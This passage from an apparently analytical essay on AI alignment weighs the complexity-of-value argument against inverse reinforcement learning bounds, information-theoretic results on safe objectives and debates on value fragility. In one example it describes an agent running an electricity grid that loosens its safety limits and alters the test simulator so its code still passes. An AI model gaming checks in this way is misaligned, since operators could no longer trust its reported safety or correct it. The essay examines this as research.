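Here ε is how far the learner's total reward may fall short of the expert's, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and γ makes later rewards count for less, like β in Bellman's equation. With the essay's values of ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the term ε(1 − γ) is 0.001. This gives

k = 10: 20 / 0.000001 × ln(400) ≈ 120 million

k = 1,000: 2,000 / 0.000001 × ln(40,000) ≈ 21 billion

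The essay's arithmetic is therefore correct. It concludes that learning complex values is hopeless because it would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, and that fewer dimensions would reduce the number by a factor of about 200 (more exactly, 177). But the formula doesn't support this conclusion, because it shows only that this many demonstrations are always enough, not that a learner needs that many.

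The difference can be very large. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a later and tighter guarantee of the same kind, by Syed and Schapire, in small grid worlds with eight features. After one demonstration, it limited the learner's loss to 142.59 units of reward, which was uninformative because no policy in these worlds could lose more than 10. Brown and Niekum's own method, which searched for reward functions that made the demonstrator's choices likely, gave an average limit of 0.94 after one demonstration. Syed and Schapire's guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to give the same limit.

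Their driving simulation shows where the improvement comes from. They gave the learner one demonstration by a driver who changed lanes at random and never hit anyone. One policy they evaluated tried to hit other cars, and another avoided them but preferred the right-hand lane. A worst-case comparison of average features rated the one that tried to hit cars as safer. Even a terrible driver spends little time colliding, so the difference in lanes looked larger than the difference in collisions. Brown and Niekum's method ranked the careful policy first because it took into account that the demonstrator had kept steering around other cars.

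That method has to assume how well the demonstrator pursues her goals. When demonstrators moved at random a fifth of the time but the method treated them as nearly perfect, it often underestimated how much the learner would lose. A few examples can therefore convey a lot about someone's values, but only if the learner has a good idea of how that person makes mistakes, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

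The essay's numbers are also too large for the tolerance it describes. It calls ε = 0.1 a tolerance of 10 per cent, but a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so 0.1 is only a thousandth of the largest possible total. A tolerance of 10 per cent would be ε = 10, which reduces the numbers to about 12,000 and 2.1 million. The long horizon then doesn't affect them, because ε(1 − γ) is 0.1 whatever γ is.

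Most importantly for the complexity argument, k counts features, not bits. A thousand 10-bit weights would fit in about 1.3 kilobytes, but specifying the features could take far more, just as a model's direction for "elephant" is useless without the network around it. A single feature called "how good the situation is" would even reduce k to 1, but the whole difficulty would then lie in defining it. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner already knows the features.

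### How much information would a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum amount of information, which is closer to what the complexity argument requires. They consider a very capable agent that cares only about outcomes and picks the attainable one its reward function ranks highest. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to attain, so the reward function has to rank a safe outcome highest in many different circumstances.

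In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, v the required probability that the agent's choice is safe, and a the probability that any particular outcome is attainable. The designer must then supply at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the agent has to choose a safe one 90 per cent of the time. The expression in square brackets is then 8.5 bits. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the designer has to supply at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte. In effect, she is listing about a million safe outcomes so that the agent can probably reach one of them.

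Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to be far worse. They estimate that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. In another of their examples, an agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks once she thought of them, but she could not list every trick in advance.

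The enormous totals depend on an assumption that Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In their main theorem, knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other, so the designer's values have no pattern. Human values do have patterns. For example, someone who doesn't want her house to burn down on Monday won't want it to burn down on Tuesday either. A second theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes that are equally good, but it still assumes that the groups are unrelated.

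A designer never has to supply more information than a full description of her values contains, however many outcomes there are. The theorem shows how much she would have to specify if her values had almost no structure. Because it assumes this lack of structure, we can't use it to show that human values are complex. The assumption is false on the heuristics reading with fitness as the objective, and on any reading that gives values a short description.

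### Does every value have to be right?

A system that learned every human value but one might still create a future that most people would regard as a terrible waste. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, the missing value is boredom, and the system might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

Carlsmith thinks such examples depend on how hard the system optimises and on what its values are. A system that wanted at least one paperclip and a system that wanted as many as possible could both be content with a universe full of paperclips. A system with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave much like an honest one in ordinary situations, and very differently only when it searched through very unusual options. Value fragility is also less of a threat if a system cares even slightly about what other agents want. If it could get almost everything it wanted from one galaxy, slight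 concern for people might lead it to leave them the others.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result about less capable agents. If some uninformed policies are better than others, then however little information the designer provides, some combination of a reward function and a limit on optimisation lets the agent do better than one that knows nothing. Developers already limit optimisation in this way by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping its training early. These limits make the system less capable, so competing developers have a reason to relax them.

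Wei Dai raised a different possibility in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, that complex values could lead to a simple outcome. He imagines an alien who has every ordinary human value but wants above all to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. Until he can do this, he lives much like anyone else. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe will become very simple.

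Dai suspects that people may resemble this alien more than they realise. Most human values seem to need limited resources; a person can enjoy only so many friendships, for example. If only a few values can be satisfied further by adding ever more resources, those few will largely determine what happens to the rest of the universe. Developers might then get nearly everything people want by giving a superintelligent system only those values, and the list might be short enough to write by hand. This would weaken the complexity argument even if the ends reading is correct.

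For example, suppose friendship can contribute at most 100 units of value to the future, while every happy life contributes one. In a village of 50 people, friendship could supply two thirds of the total. Among a trillion people, it would supply about one part in ten billion, so a system that ignored friendship would lose almost nothing by this measure.

Dai notes that this works only if values are additive. If the value of a life is its happiness multiplied by the quality of its friendships, a system that ignores friendship could lose all of that value. Many human values seem to interact this way, since most people would not want a long and comfortable life without friends or freedom. Dai also says he doesn't know which of his own values scale.

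A person's number of descendants could keep growing as long as there were new planets to settle, which is true of few other things people might want. So even a weak desire for descendants could influence the far future more than a strong desire for friendship, although a person with both desires might choose to have only one child.
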